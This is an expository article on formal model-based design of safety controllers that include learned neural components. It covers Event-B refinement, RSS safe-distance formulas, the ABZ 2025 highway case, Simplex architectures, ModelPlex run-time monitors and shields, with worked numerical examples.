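# Model-based design from an informal description when part of the controller is a learned black box

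## How a controller is built from an informal description, and what a learned part changes

In model-based design, engineers develop a system through an explicit model, which they simulate, check and refine before and while they build the system. They use it where a fault can kill, such as in train protection, dialysis machines and cars. The controller is the part of the system that reads the sensors and sets the brakes, motors or valves. The plant is the physical system and surroundings that the controller acts on. Work usually starts from an informal description, a document in ordinary language that sets out what the system must do and what its builders may assume. Engineers turn this document into a mathematical model, find vague or contradictory passages as they do so, and revise both the document and the model until they agree.

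This workflow was developed for controllers that people write down as rules. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets its behaviour from training, and a reader can't interpret the numbers stored in it. People disagree about how much of the workflow still applies when such a network takes over part of the control, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what the workflow does for an ordinary controller.

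### From description to code

The sentences of the description need sorting first. A requirement is something the system must bring about; an assumption is something its builders take to be true of the world around it. Hallerstede, Jastram and Ladenberger (2012), in *A Method and Tool for Tracing Requirements into Specifications*, sort the description of a lift this way. That the door must stay closed while the cage moves is a requirement. That the cage takes a fixed time to travel from one floor to the next is an assumption, because the controller has no influence on it. They then add a specification, which describes the controller purely in terms of things it shares with its surroundings, such as a call button or a door command. One condition ties the three together:

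assumptions ∧ specification ⇒ requirements

If the world behaves as assumed and the controller behaves as specified, the requirements hold. Contradictory assumptions make this statement true for any controller, so engineers also have to check that the assumptions can all be true at once. Some of the reasoning also depends on human judgment. For a lift with N floors, a door-opening time t_s and a travel time t_f, Hallerstede and colleagues argue informally that the cage reaches any given floor within (2N − 3)(t_s + t_f) time units. The client has to decide whether passengers will accept that wait.

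Few descriptions can be sorted as written. Sayar and Souquières (2020), in *Formalization of Requirements for Correct Systems*, rewrite them as short numbered sentences and keep a glossary that pairs each formal name with the phrase it stands for. The glossary exposes two common faults, which are using several names for the same thing and using the same name for different things.

The next step is to write an abstract model. Sayar and Souquières write theirs in Event-B, a formal language for whole systems that grew out of the B method for software. An Event-B model has a static part, called the context, which contains sets, constants and axioms about them. It also has a dynamic part, called the machine, which contains variables and the events that change them. Each event has a guard, the condition under which it can happen, and an action, the change it makes. The machine also has invariants,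 which are conditions that hold at the start and that every event preserves, so they always hold.

*IVOIRE* (Stock, Vu and colleagues, 2022), a project report on validation, gives a small B model of a crossing with one light for cars and one for pedestrians. Both lights start at red, and the safety requirement is that at least one is always red. The model has a variable for each light, and its invariant is exactly the safety requirement. The event that turns the pedestrians' light green has the guard that both lights are red. To show that this event preserves the invariant, a prover assumes the invariant and the guard, then tries to derive the invariant for the state after the event. This is easy because the cars' light was red and the event doesn't change it. If a modeller weakened the guard to require only that the pedestrians' light is red, the prover would also have to cover the case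 in which the cars' light is already green. In that case the event would make both lights green, so the invariant could not be derived.

A formula of this kind is called a proof obligation, and proving it is called discharging it. Tools generate the obligations from the model. They cover the preservation of invariants, theorems, the well-definedness of expressions (no division by zero, for example) and the correctness of refinement, which is discussed below. If an obligation remains unproved, the model may be wrong, or it may be correct but the prover needs human help. Following earlier work on the B method, Sayar and Souquières also allow for a model that nobody can prove or refute as it stands, in which case both the description and the model need to be re-examined. Finding the source of a failed proof still takes a specialist considerable effort.

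All of this is verification, which checks that a design meets its formal specification. Proof helps much less with validation, which checks that the specification captures what people meant. For example, a crossing where both lights are stuck on red always satisfies the safety invariant. It also meets the liveness requirement, listed by Stock and colleagues, that both lights be red infinitely often. But it fails a scenario from the same list, in which the cars' light goes from red to red-and-yellow, green, yellow and back to red while the pedestrians wait.

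Engineers check scenarios by animation. A tool such as ProB executes the model step by step, lists the events possible in the current state and displays the result, so a signalling engineer or nurse who can't read the mathematics can still point out wrong behaviour. The modeller can save the steps as a trace and replay it after every change, as a programmer reruns a test.

Stock and colleagues want such checks to have the same standing as proof obligations. Their validation obligation consists of one or more validation tasks, attached to a model to check one requirement. A task specifies the model, a technique and its parameters, and it either succeeds or fails. The obligation combines the results with logical operators. For the rule that one light is always red, the task is to run a model checker, a program that searches the reachable states, on the formula "always, pedestrians red or cars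 red". For the cars' cycle, the task is a replay. Some tasks stay manual, with a domain expert looking at a diagram. When an obligation fails, the modeller has to ask whether the task misrepresents the requirement, the requirement conflicts with another one, or the model is wrong. A failed check can therefore lead to a change in the description.

A well-documented railway example is hybrid level 3, a variant of the European Train Control System that divides the track into virtual sections and works out which are free, partly from trains' position reports. If a train loses wagons, the track behind it is not safe to release, so the reports also cover the train's integrity, meaning whether it is still complete. In 2017 the company Thales asked researchers at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf to help build a demonstrator, and the team translated the whole specification into B. Trains could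 report four integrity values, but the specification recognised only three. Its rules for freeing a section also used two other terms, "integer" and "not integer", without defining which reported values counted as which. A reader can easily miss such a gap, but the model needs a definite function from the reported values to these terms, so the modellers had to choose an interpretation themselves. They found several dozen important issues, and many of the resulting changes went into two new versions of the specification.

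Once the description and the abstract model agree, engineers add detail by refinement, which means moving from an abstract model to a more detailed one and proving that the detailed one does nothing the abstract one forbids. In Event-B, part of that proof is showing that the guard of the detailed event implies the guard of the abstract event, so that the detailed event can happen only when the abstract one could. Safety properties proved for the abstract model then hold for the more detailed ones. Stock and colleagues refine their crossing by adding a controller that queues commands and lights that change colour only on command, and they don't have to prove the one-red rule again. After the last refinement, a tool translates the model into a programming language, or programmers write the code by hand. The Düsseldorf team instead ran the B model itself in ProB, in real time, with real trains.

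Evidence of how well this works in industry comes mostly from railways. *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020) reviews 25 years of B and Event-B. For the driverless metro line 14 in Paris, engineers wrote over 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada. Nobody found a bug after the proof was complete, either in the later tests or in service since October 1998. A typical automatic train pilot produces 23,000 proof obligations, of which the tools discharge 83 per cent automatically. This account comes from a firm that specialises in the method, but Lecomte and colleagues are open about the difficulties. A project to take microchips from specification to circuit by the same route worked technically but was not adopted, partly because it tied up their best people. Their most laborious model took 190 iterations and five major restructurings to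 settle.

The train pilot also had 110,000 lines of handwritten code outside the B model and its proof, for functions that are not critical to safety. Engineers have long left parts of a system unproved, but a learned controller is a harder case because it makes the decisions on which safety depends.

### The ABZ 2025 highway case

ABZ, a conference series on B, Event-B and related formal methods, sets case studies for research groups to model. For 2025, Leuschel, Vu and Rutenkolk described a safety controller for autonomous driving on a highway. The description came with trained driving agents, each a program that observes the traffic and picks the next action for one car, the ego car.

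The central requirement, labelled SAF, is that there are no collisions. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues assume that there is at least one vehicle on the highway, all vehicles drive in the same direction, and the number of lanes stays constant. The description also fixes values such as the length, width and top speed of the vehicles. Control runs in cycles of t seconds. At the start of each cycle, the ego car observes its surroundings and chooses one of five actions, which it keeps until the next cycle: go faster, go slower, stay idle, move one lane left or move one lane right. Other vehicles don't follow these cycles, so a car ahead may brake and then accelerate within a single cycle.

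The ABZ description leaves out details needed to model the system, so Bombarda and colleagues wrote down eleven further assumptions, some of which they learned by reading the simulator's code and experimenting with it. For example, the agent observes only its own car and the four closest vehicles ahead, up to a range of 200 m. Positions refer to the centre of a vehicle, so the gap between two cars is one car length shorter than the difference in position. A car that is changing lanes occupies both lanes. A study presented at the VERDI workshop (2025) found little structured information about vehicles' surroundings in the literature on automated driving, and then compared the ABZ description with a separate framework of functional requirements for automated vehicles.

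*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) simplifies the single-lane case. Two cars of equal length drive along a straight road, and neither reverses. Speed, acceleration and braking have limits, and the ego car can always brake at a guaranteed minimum rate. It observes the other car at least once every T seconds, at intervals that may vary. The controller has three outputs, for braking, idling and accelerating, although the supplied agents turned out to act on the car somewhat differently.

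Those agents were trained with deep Q-learning. In Q-learning, a program learns to estimate, for each situation and action, the total reward it will receive if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. It then takes the action with the highest estimate. The method is "deep" when a neural network computes the estimates. In training, the base agent received penalties for collisions and rewards for high speed and for staying in the right lane. The adversarial agent received rewards for collisions, high speed and frequent lane changes, which makes it useful for testing. The case has one agent of each kind for a single-lane road and another of each for a multi-lane road.

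On their own, the agents behave much as their rewards would suggest. Bombarda and colleagues ran each one 50 times, for up to 100 simulated seconds with one decision per second. The adversarial agents crashed in every run. The base agent crashed in four of its 50 runs on the multi-lane road and in none on the single lane. The lack of crashes on the single lane may partly reflect poor driving, since the agent slows to a stop when no car is in view.

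The code repository, *ABZ 2025 Case Study*, contains commands for training and testing agents, so research groups can also produce their own. It also describes five driving scenarios in pictures and words. In one, the ego car closes in on a car in its lane and brakes to keep its distance. In another, two cars in the outermost lanes both decide to move to the centre lane while keeping safe distances. A modeller could replay each scenario as a validation task once "safe distance" is defined.

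### Turning "no collisions" into a distance

No controller can guarantee SAF as written. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car surrounded by others on a busy highway, where nothing it does can prevent them from hitting it. The paper proposes a weaker requirement, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), under which the car must never cause a collision, provided that other road users keep within stated limits. The ABZ description suggests the same model. For one car following another in a single lane, RSS amounts to keeping a safe distance.

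The distance comes from a worst case. The front car brakes as hard as the model allows. For a response time ρ the rear car does not react, and in the meantime it may even be accelerating at its maximum rate a. Then it brakes, at no less than a guaranteed rate b_r, until it stands still. During the response time it covers v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², where v_r is its speed at the outset, and it ends up at speed v_r + a·ρ. A car at speed v that brakes at rate b needs v²/(2b) to stop. With v_f for the speed of the front car and b_f for its hardest braking, the safe distance is what the rear car covers minus what the front car covers:

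d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

As an illustration, suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is one second, and the acceleration and both cars' braking are 5 m/s². In that second the rear car accelerates to 35 m/s and covers 30 + 2.5 = 32.5 m, then needs another 35²/10 = 122.5 m to stop. The front car stops within 30²/10 = 90 m. The safe distance is therefore 32.5 + 122.5 − 90 = 65 m. Changing one value at a time gives the following.

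| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 65 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 31 m |
| Front car can brake at 8 m/s² | 99 m |
| Rear car can count on only 3 m/s² | 147 m |
| Front car stands still | 155 m |

The weaker rear brake more than doubles the distance. The ego car's safety therefore depends heavily on values that nobody can observe from the driving seat, especially the braking power of the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat these parameters as assumptions about other road users and want regulators to set them. Setting b_f very high is cautious, but in the limit it treats every car ahead as stationary, as in the last row, and makes normal traffic impossible. Sensor range is also a limit, because with a rear brake of 3 m/s² and a stationary car ahead, the formula gives 237 m, which is further than the agents in the ABZ simulator can see.

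Engineers need an invariant that each step can preserve, and "the cars have not touched" is too weak. Two cars a metre apart satisfy it, but if the rear one is 20 m/s faster, they will collide within a tenth of a second whatever the controller does. RSS pairs a stronger condition with a rule for the rear car. When the gap falls below d, the rear car may do anything during the response time except exceed the acceleration a. It must then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that no collision can occur between one safe moment and the next, and so none occurs at all.

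Prebet and colleagues arrive at a similar invariant: if both cars braked at once, the front one as hard as possible and the ego car at its guaranteed rate, they would stop without touching. Their no-collision theorem also assumes this condition holds at the start, because a crash is already unavoidable from some starting positions.

The proof of the RSS formula also depends on a condition that is easy to miss in the formula: the rear car's guaranteed braking must be weaker than the front car's hardest braking. The formula still works if the two are equal, as in the worked example, but it can fail if the rear car brakes harder. If b_r is 8 m/s² and the other values stay the same, the formula gives 19 m. After the response second, the gap has shrunk by 5 m and the rear car is 10 m/s faster. Its better brakes remove that difference at 3 m/s per second, which takes 3.3 seconds, and the gap shrinks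 by another 16.7 m in that time. The gap closes by almost 22 m in total, so the cars collide. The formula misses this because it compares only where the cars would finally stop. The mistake is easy to make because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_r for robotic cars, which brake more effectively. Prebet and colleagues put the ordering of the two braking rates into their model as an explicit constraint. The workflow is good at catching such mistakes because the engineer has to discharge the proof obligation rather than just copy the formula.

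### What training removes

An engineer who wrote the ego controller by hand could now complete the workflow. The abstract model would contain an event that brakes when the gap is no larger than d. Later models can refine the event's guard, and a reviewer can check the event against the RSS lemma. The event is also linked to SAF, so if the client changes SAF, the engineer can see which part of the controller to revisit.

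The trained agent has no guard, event or named variable for following distance. The single-lane networks that Prebet and colleagues describe take observations as input and output three numbers, one for each action, and the agent takes the action with the largest number. The network computes these numbers through layers of arithmetic with weights set by training, and whatever it does about following distance is somewhere in those layers. Refinement proofs work by comparing guards, events and variables, which is why some critics hold that refinement fails for networks altogether.

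The closest thing the base agent had to a requirement was the penalty for collisions, which was one term in a sum. Training can trade that penalty against a bonus for speed, whereas an invariant must always hold. Repair is also different. When the proof for the traffic light fails, the engineer adds a condition to one guard and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. After the base agent crashes, the engineer can change the rewards and retrain it, but the new network may also behave differently in situations the old one handled well. Anyone can still animate the agent by running it in the simulator and watching, but each run only shows how the agent behaved in that run.

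The losses affect only the inside of the controller. The requirements, assumptions, plant model and safe distance stay the same no matter who or what is driving, and engineers can write, prove and validate them before any network exists.

People call a network of this kind a black box in two senses. In the first, the engineer has white-box access to an unreadable component: they have all the weights and can compute anything from them, but find no logic that a person could follow. In the second, the engineer has only input-output access and sees just the network's inputs and outputs, because the supplier keeps the network secret or the chosen method ignores its internals.

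Both kinds of access occur in work on the highway case. Bombarda and colleagues observe only the agent's inputs and outputs, which they contrast with their own "gray-box" approach, in which a system offers probes into its internal operation. Prebet and colleagues also check a network's actions from outside, but they add what they call white-box verification, in which a tool analyzes the network's actual weights and needs no explanation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the term differently. They call RSS a white-box model, meaning that people can interpret it. In that sense no network in the case study is a white box, even when all its weights are available.

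A carmaker that buys a driving network without access to its weights can still check each action before it reaches the brakes, but the carmaker cannot prove what the network will do on untested inputs.

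## The case for modelling the learned part as free to do anything and checking its actions at run time

Some engineers base their safety argument entirely on checking each action before it reaches the brakes. Their formal model contains a controller that may choose any action, followed by a test that lets through only actions they have proved safe. Because the proof assumes nothing about how the controller chooses, it holds for any controller whose actions go through the test, including an ABZ agent, the same agent after retraining, a rival supplier's network or a random number generator.

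The proof also still holds after the network is retrained to repair it, because it doesn't mention any particular network. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which applied the idea to agents that learn from rewards, says more generally that the run-time mechanism depends only on the inputs and outputs it observes, a model of the surroundings and the formal specification.

The unverified part can even be a person. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) describes a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine after surgery. The drug can kill and nobody can verify a patient, yet the pump as a whole must be safe whatever the patient does. In aircraft, a flight guidance system too complex to be certified at the highest level sends steering commands to an autopilot that has that certification, and the overall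 flight control must still meet that level. On this view, a neural network is another component of this kind.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers can verify a slow program, bubble sort, but not a fast one. They let the fast program work on the list through a small verified module, which allows it to reorder the items but not to add, delete or change any. When the fast program finishes, the module checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong, or if the fast program overruns a time limit, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always a correctly sorted list, whatever the fast program tries to do.

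Control is harder, because an engineer often can't tell from a single steering command whether it is correct. Sha therefore tests only whether the command would leave the plant in a state where a simple controller could still keep it stable. The check blocks any command that might take the plant outside these states and allows all others, even poor ones.

Simplex, the architecture built around this test, has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but comes with no guarantee, a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and a decision module that observes the plant and chooses which of the two is in control. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used Simplex to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running, and only later used it for neural networks.

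The fallback only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety, not do the advanced controller's job. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this asymmetry as fundamental to Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an extreme case, an aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground whose fallback is one fixed manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull. The Boeing 777 has a far more capable fallback. Sha reports that its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years, and that the newer, more complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the old laws can handle.

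In the classic design, the safety proof depends on the fallback and the decision module, and once the fallback takes over, it stays in control permanently. One borderline action by a driving network would then end its use for the rest of the trip. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds rules for handing control back and retrains the network during operation to make it safer. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback in advance, because run-time checks can cover its commands too. In that paper's case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the neural networks occasionally output unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevents collisions.

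### Deriving the switching rule in Event-B

The decision module needs a rule for switching to the fallback early enough to prevent a crash, but not so early that the network hardly ever drives. In *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), Kobayashi, Bondu and Ishikawa obtained such a rule from the ordinary Event-B workflow. Their version of Simplex comes from *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), which adapts the design to systems made of several interacting components.

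Their car has to leave the traffic and stop at a marked point on the shoulder. In the last stage of the manoeuvre it is already on the shoulder, at position x with speed v. The marked point is at position X, and comfortable braking slows the car at rate b. The car can still stop in time as long as the remaining distance is at least its braking distance:

X − x ≥ v² / (2b)

This braking condition is the main invariant, and three machines, each refining the one before, show how the controller preserves it.

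The first machine treats the whole controller as one unit, with a single event that picks a new position and speed in each cycle. The event's guards require that the new values satisfy the invariants and that the car can physically reach them, given its maximum acceleration and hardest braking. Preserving the invariants is trivial at this stage because the guards require it. The machine does not specify how a controller could do so.

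The second machine introduces the learned controller, the fallback and the decision module, with a variable that records which controller is active. It has four events, one for each combination of which controller is active in the current cycle and which will be active in the next. In the events where the learned controller is driving, Kobayashi and colleagues remove the guard that requires the braking condition. The learned controller may pick any speed that the engine and brakes allow, including full acceleration towards the marked point. The guard that keeps the speed between zero and the legal limit stays in place, so the learned controller isn't completely free. Something outside the model, such as a speed governor, would have to enforce that range.

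When modellers remove a guard, they must prove in the refinement proof that the condition it enforced still holds. This depends on a second invariant: whenever the learned controller is active, the braking condition would still hold after one more cycle at maximum acceleration.

The events must also preserve this second invariant, and Kobayashi and colleagues derived the switching rule while trying to prove that they do. Looking one cycle ahead is not enough, because a decision to switch takes effect only in the next cycle. Suppose, for example, that a cycle lasts one second, comfortable braking is 5 m/s², maximum acceleration is 2 m/s², and the car is 30 m from the marked point, travelling at 10 m/s with the learned controller active.

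After one second of full acceleration, the car has covered 11 m and reached 12 m/s. It has 19 m left and needs 14.4 m to stop, so a one-cycle check passes and the learned controller keeps control for the next cycle too. If it accelerates again, the car covers another 13 m and reaches 14 m/s, with 6 m left and 19.6 m needed to stop. A two-cycle check accounts for this second cycle and requires at least 43.6 m at the start. At 30 m the check fails and triggers the switch. The learned controller finishes its current cycle, and the fallback takes over with 19 m left, which is enough to stop.

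The third machine defines the fallback as cruising at constant speed and then braking to stop exactly at the marked point. From 19 m away at 12 m/s, the fallback cruises for about 0.4 seconds and brakes for 2.4. This concrete motion replaces the guards that only required a good result, and the refinement proof shows that the motion achieves that result.

Kobayashi and colleagues apply the same pattern to an earlier stage, in which the car changes lanes behind another vehicle. Their proof assumes that the other vehicle keeps a constant speed, an assumption absent from the ABZ description. They also leave out sensor errors, for which they suggest safety margins. They had to discharge every proof obligation by hand, because Event-B needs a language extension for real numbers and the automatic provers handle it poorly. The study is best read as a demonstration of method. The proofs do not depend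 on how the learned controller works, and the most delicate part of the design, the two-cycle rule, came from a proof obligation rather than an engineer's intuition about safety margins.

### Control envelopes and the monitors derived from them

Event-B works best for discrete steps, but a car moves continuously between control decisions. Differential dynamic logic, which the theorem prover KeYmaera X uses, handles both. Its models are hybrid programs, which combine program steps with differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of program α, and ⟨α⟩φ means that φ holds after at least one run.

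Prebet and colleagues introduce the method with a toy car on a line. The car is at position p and has to stay at a positive position. The controller sets the velocity v directly, with immediate effect, and it runs at least once every T seconds. The control part of the model is

v := ∗; ?(p + T·v > 0)

The first step gives v an arbitrary value, and the second allows the program to continue only if the test holds. This is a control envelope, a model of all the actions proved safe in each state, which leaves open which of them the controller takes. The plant part lets the position change at rate v for at most T seconds. KeYmaera X then proves

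T > 0 ∧ p > 0 → [(control; plant)*] p > 0

where the star means any number of repetitions. If the car starts at a positive position, it remains at one however long it drives.

The proof is by induction. In the inductive step, the car is at p + t·v after t seconds, with t no larger than T. If v is zero or positive, the car is no closer to zero than before. If v is negative, its position is lowest at t = T, where it equals p + T·v, which the test has already shown to be positive. So p > 0 is an invariant.

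At p = 10 and T = 2, the test is 10 + 2v > 0, so any velocity above −5 passes. If the controller chooses −4, the car may be as far back as p = 2 at the next decision, where only velocities above −1 pass. A controller that always tries to reverse at full speed is therefore limited to lower and lower reverse speeds, and the car never reaches zero. Standing still passes at every positive position, so the controller always has at least one safe choice.

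The theorem is about a mathematical program, and the car runs a network. *ModelPlex*, a method described by Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, connects the two by turning the envelope into a run-time monitor, a check that each proposed action lies inside the envelope. It starts from the question of whether at least one run of the envelope leads from the values before the decision to the values after it. With a plus sign for the values afterwards, and with the clock reset counted as part of the control step, the question for the toy car reads

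⟨control⟩ (p = p⁺ ∧ v = v⁺ ∧ t = t⁺)

A computer on board can't evaluate this quickly, because the program contains an arbitrary choice. The prover simplifies it beforehand. The control program can pick any v with p + T·v > 0, it leaves p alone, and it sets the clock to zero. Some run therefore ends in the observed values exactly if some v passes the test and equals v⁺. Only v⁺ itself can do that, so the arbitrary choice disappears:

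p⁺ = p ∧ p + T·v⁺ > 0 ∧ t⁺ = 0

Checking the formula while the car drives takes only arithmetic on measured numbers, because the logical work is done once beforehand. The same proof calculus that verified the model guarantees that the formula is correct. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that the safety proof applies to any state that satisfies the monitor, because the verified program could have produced that state.

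The monitor has to check each action while the controller can still replace it. Mitsch and Platzer point out that monitoring the safety condition itself is too late, since the system is already unsafe when the condition fails. In the toy car, a monitor that tests only p > 0 accepts a velocity of −6 at p = 10 and raises the alarm when the car is at −2. Monitoring the invariant has the same weakness.

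The physical system can also deviate from the model even when the controller acts correctly. Mitsch and Platzer use a water tank to illustrate monitors for both the controller and the model. The tank must not exceed its maximum level m, the controller chooses a flow of at most 1 litre per second in or out, and it runs at least once every ε seconds. When the level is x, the envelope allows an inflow of at most (m − x)/ε. A controller monitor checks each chosen flow against this limit, and a model monitor checks whether the tank behaves as the model predicts. For example, if the tank holds 5 litres and the inflow is half a litre per second, the model gives 6 litres after two seconds. If the tank then holds 7 litres, a valve may have failed and the proof no longer applies. In practice, the model monitor needs some tolerance for effects that the model leaves out.

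A model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened, so Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which tests whether an action would stay safe even under the worst deviation within a stated bound. Suppose the tank holds 9 of its 10 litres and the controller runs every two seconds. The ordinary limit on inflow is 0.5 litres per second. If the true inflow can exceed the chosen one by up to 0.2, the limit falls to 0.3. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), these monitors differ from those in Simplex because they cover the physics and because the method synthesises them from the verified model and proves them correct.

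For the highway, Prebet and colleagues build an envelope of the same form, with accelerations in place of velocities. When the ego car is behind the other car, the test is the earlier invariant with a delay added. The ego car is assumed to keep the proposed acceleration until its next decision, at most T seconds later, and then brake. If the two cars would still stop without touching, the action is inside the envelope. If not, the model replaces it with braking at the guaranteed rate or harder. The theorem covers trips of any length and braking power that varies within its limits.

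That envelope still allows any acceleration, so Prebet and colleagues write a second model to match the network's three outputs. This model lets the outputs take any values, selects the action with the largest output, and then applies the same test. They prove that it refines the first model, so the no-collision theorem carries over. Refinement therefore remains useful when the controller includes a network, although neither model describes anything the network learned.

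### What happens to a rejected action

In the earlier worked example, both cars travel at 30 m/s, decisions are one second apart, and acceleration and braking are both 5 m/s². With these values, accelerating is inside the envelope if the gap exceeds 65 m, the same figure as under RSS. Idling needs more than 30 m, the distance the ego car covers before it can react. Braking is safe at any gap because both cars stop in the same distance. If the network ranks accelerating first, idling second and braking third, and the gap is too small for accelerating, the car's action depends on how the designers handle a rejected first choice.

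| Gap | Actions inside the envelope | Fallback replaces a rejected action | Best-ranked safe action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 65 m | Accelerate, idle, brake | Accelerate | Accelerate |
| Between 30 and 65 m | Idle, brake | Brake | Idle |
| Under 30 m | Brake | Brake | Brake |

The third column describes how VeriPhy works. The monitor tests only the action that the controller proposes, and a fallback controller takes over if that action fails the test. An unsafe decision does no harm in itself because the system can discard it before it reaches the actuators, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) notes.

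*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) mainly contributes a pipeline that turns a verified model into an executable program, including the run-time check, and proves that the safety results still hold after every step. One step replaces real numbers with machine arithmetic. In the toy car, p + T·v could be slightly below zero while a rounded calculation gives a positive number, and a monitor programmed by hand might then allow the action. Another step turns a model that permits many actions into machine code that has to take one. Bohrer and colleagues used three theorem provers, partly to check one with another, and ran the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary robotics hardware.

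Overriding makes sense for a conventional controller, which returns one answer. A learned controller usually rates all its options, and the override ignores those ratings. Justified Speculative Control, a method by Fulton and Platzer that Prebet and colleagues applied to the highway, uses them. It tests every available action and takes the one that the network ranks highest among those that pass, as in the last column of the table. This makes it a shield, a mechanism that restricts a learned controller to actions known to be safe. The two methods differ when the gap is 30 to 65 m, where the shield idles and the fallback brakes. The proof covers both choices equally well.

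The methods also differ in what they do when the world stops matching the model. Mitsch and Platzer's method starts a fail-safe action. Justified Speculative Control checks safety only while the surroundings behave as modelled, and otherwise leaves the choice of action to the network, because the list of safe actions comes from the model and is unproven once the model is wrong. But the network then acts unchecked in the situations nobody foresaw, so a designer who has a dependable emergency action will probably prefer to use it.

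Both methods rely on a formula derived in advance. FOMAAD's *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking* describes a shield by Duong Dinh Tran and colleagues for the ABZ case, which does the analysis while the car is driving. In each cycle, the agent gives the shield its actions in ranked order. The shield sets a formal model to the current traffic situation and runs a model checker on the first action, searching for a future that breaks the safety rule. If it finds one, it checks the next action, and it executes the first action for which it finds none. Ordinary model checking often fails because there are too many states to explore, but this search finishes quickly because it starts from one known situation and goes only as far as the next cycle.

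The short search is also a weakness, because it can miss that an action makes a later crash unavoidable. Tran and colleagues require that the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, never falls below two seconds. Suppose the ego car drives at 30 m/s towards a stationary car 100 m ahead, with brakes of 5 m/s² and one-second cycles. If it idles for a second, 70 m remain and the time to collision is 2.3 seconds, so a one-cycle search finds no violation. But the car needs 90 m to stop, so it can no longer avoid the crash. The envelope of Prebet and colleagues allows idling here only when the gap is above 120 m, so it would make the car brake at once. A short search gives a lasting guarantee only if the rule it checks is an invariant that some action can always preserve. The two-second rule isn't such an invariant, though the RSS distance, which Tran and colleagues mention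 as another possible measure, comes closer to being one.

Reachability analysis, another way to look ahead during operation, computes the states that the plant could get into. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* describes real-time versions that finish within the available computing time and use the result to decide when to switch controllers.

### Shields computed as games

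Finding the right invariant takes skill, but for some systems a computer can find it by exhaustive search. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, which treats control as a game between the agent and its environment. In each round the agent picks an action, and then the environment picks one of that action's possible outcomes. The environment wins if the system ever enters an unsafe state. Treating the wind or other drivers as opponents ensures that the result holds whatever they do.

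The algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states, which it marks first. It then marks any state in which every action available to the agent could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no new states to mark. The unmarked states form the winning region, where the agent always has an action that keeps it in the region, whatever the environment does next. The shield permits exactly those actions.

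Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a delivery drone on a grid, where wind from the south-west can push the drone diagonally. In one cell, a building fills the squares to the east and north-east. From there, the drone crashes if it goes east and may be blown into the building if it goes north, so the algorithm marks the cell in its first round. In later rounds it marks cells further away from which the wind can force the drone into a marked cell. A drone with a good shield therefore turns away while it is still more than one move from a crash.

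The winning region plays the same part as the invariant p > 0 in the toy car, and the set of permitted actions is a control envelope. Engineers get them here by solving a game, which needs no ingenuity and takes time that grows only in proportion to the size of the model. But the basic method needs a finite number of states, and models of real surroundings can be enormous. Könighofer and colleagues report shields for environments with billions of states and expect that applications may need far more. A shield can ignore everything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination, which helps keep the model small. The formulas of Prebet and colleagues avoid enumerating states and hold for any values of speed, braking and reaction time within the stated constraints, but a person has to guide the proofs.

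A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, which suits learning methods that accept a list of forbidden actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose and replaces unsafe choices, which is easier to add to an existing agent. Both can operate during training, so the agent never has to crash to learn. If a post-shield replaces an action in training, the reward has to go to the action the car took, or the agent will credit the unsafe action with the safe one's result.

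Sometimes the environment can force an accident from every state, so no shield can give an absolute guarantee. A drone, for example, can't rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. For such cases, Könighofer and colleagues use probabilities. They call an action safe if the risk of an accident within a fixed number of steps stays below a threshold, assuming the best possible behaviour after that action. The total risk can still exceed the threshold. In one of their examples, an agent can take a risky action at each of four steps, each time with a 10 per cent chance of an accident. The shield allows it every time, because the agent could behave perfectly from then on. An agent that takes the risk at all four steps has a 34 per cent chance of an accident, although the threshold was 10 per cent.

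### What the guarantee assumes

Methods with a proved envelope guarantee that the safety condition holds for as long as the system runs, provided that the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant, the plant behaves as modelled, and every action either passes the monitor or is replaced by the fallback. The guarantee assumes nothing about the network, but it depends on all three conditions, and the toy car shows how easily each can fail. Suppose the car is again at p = 10 with T = 2, and the network chooses a velocity of −4.8. The monitor accepts this because the car will still be at least 0.4 from zero when the next decision comes.

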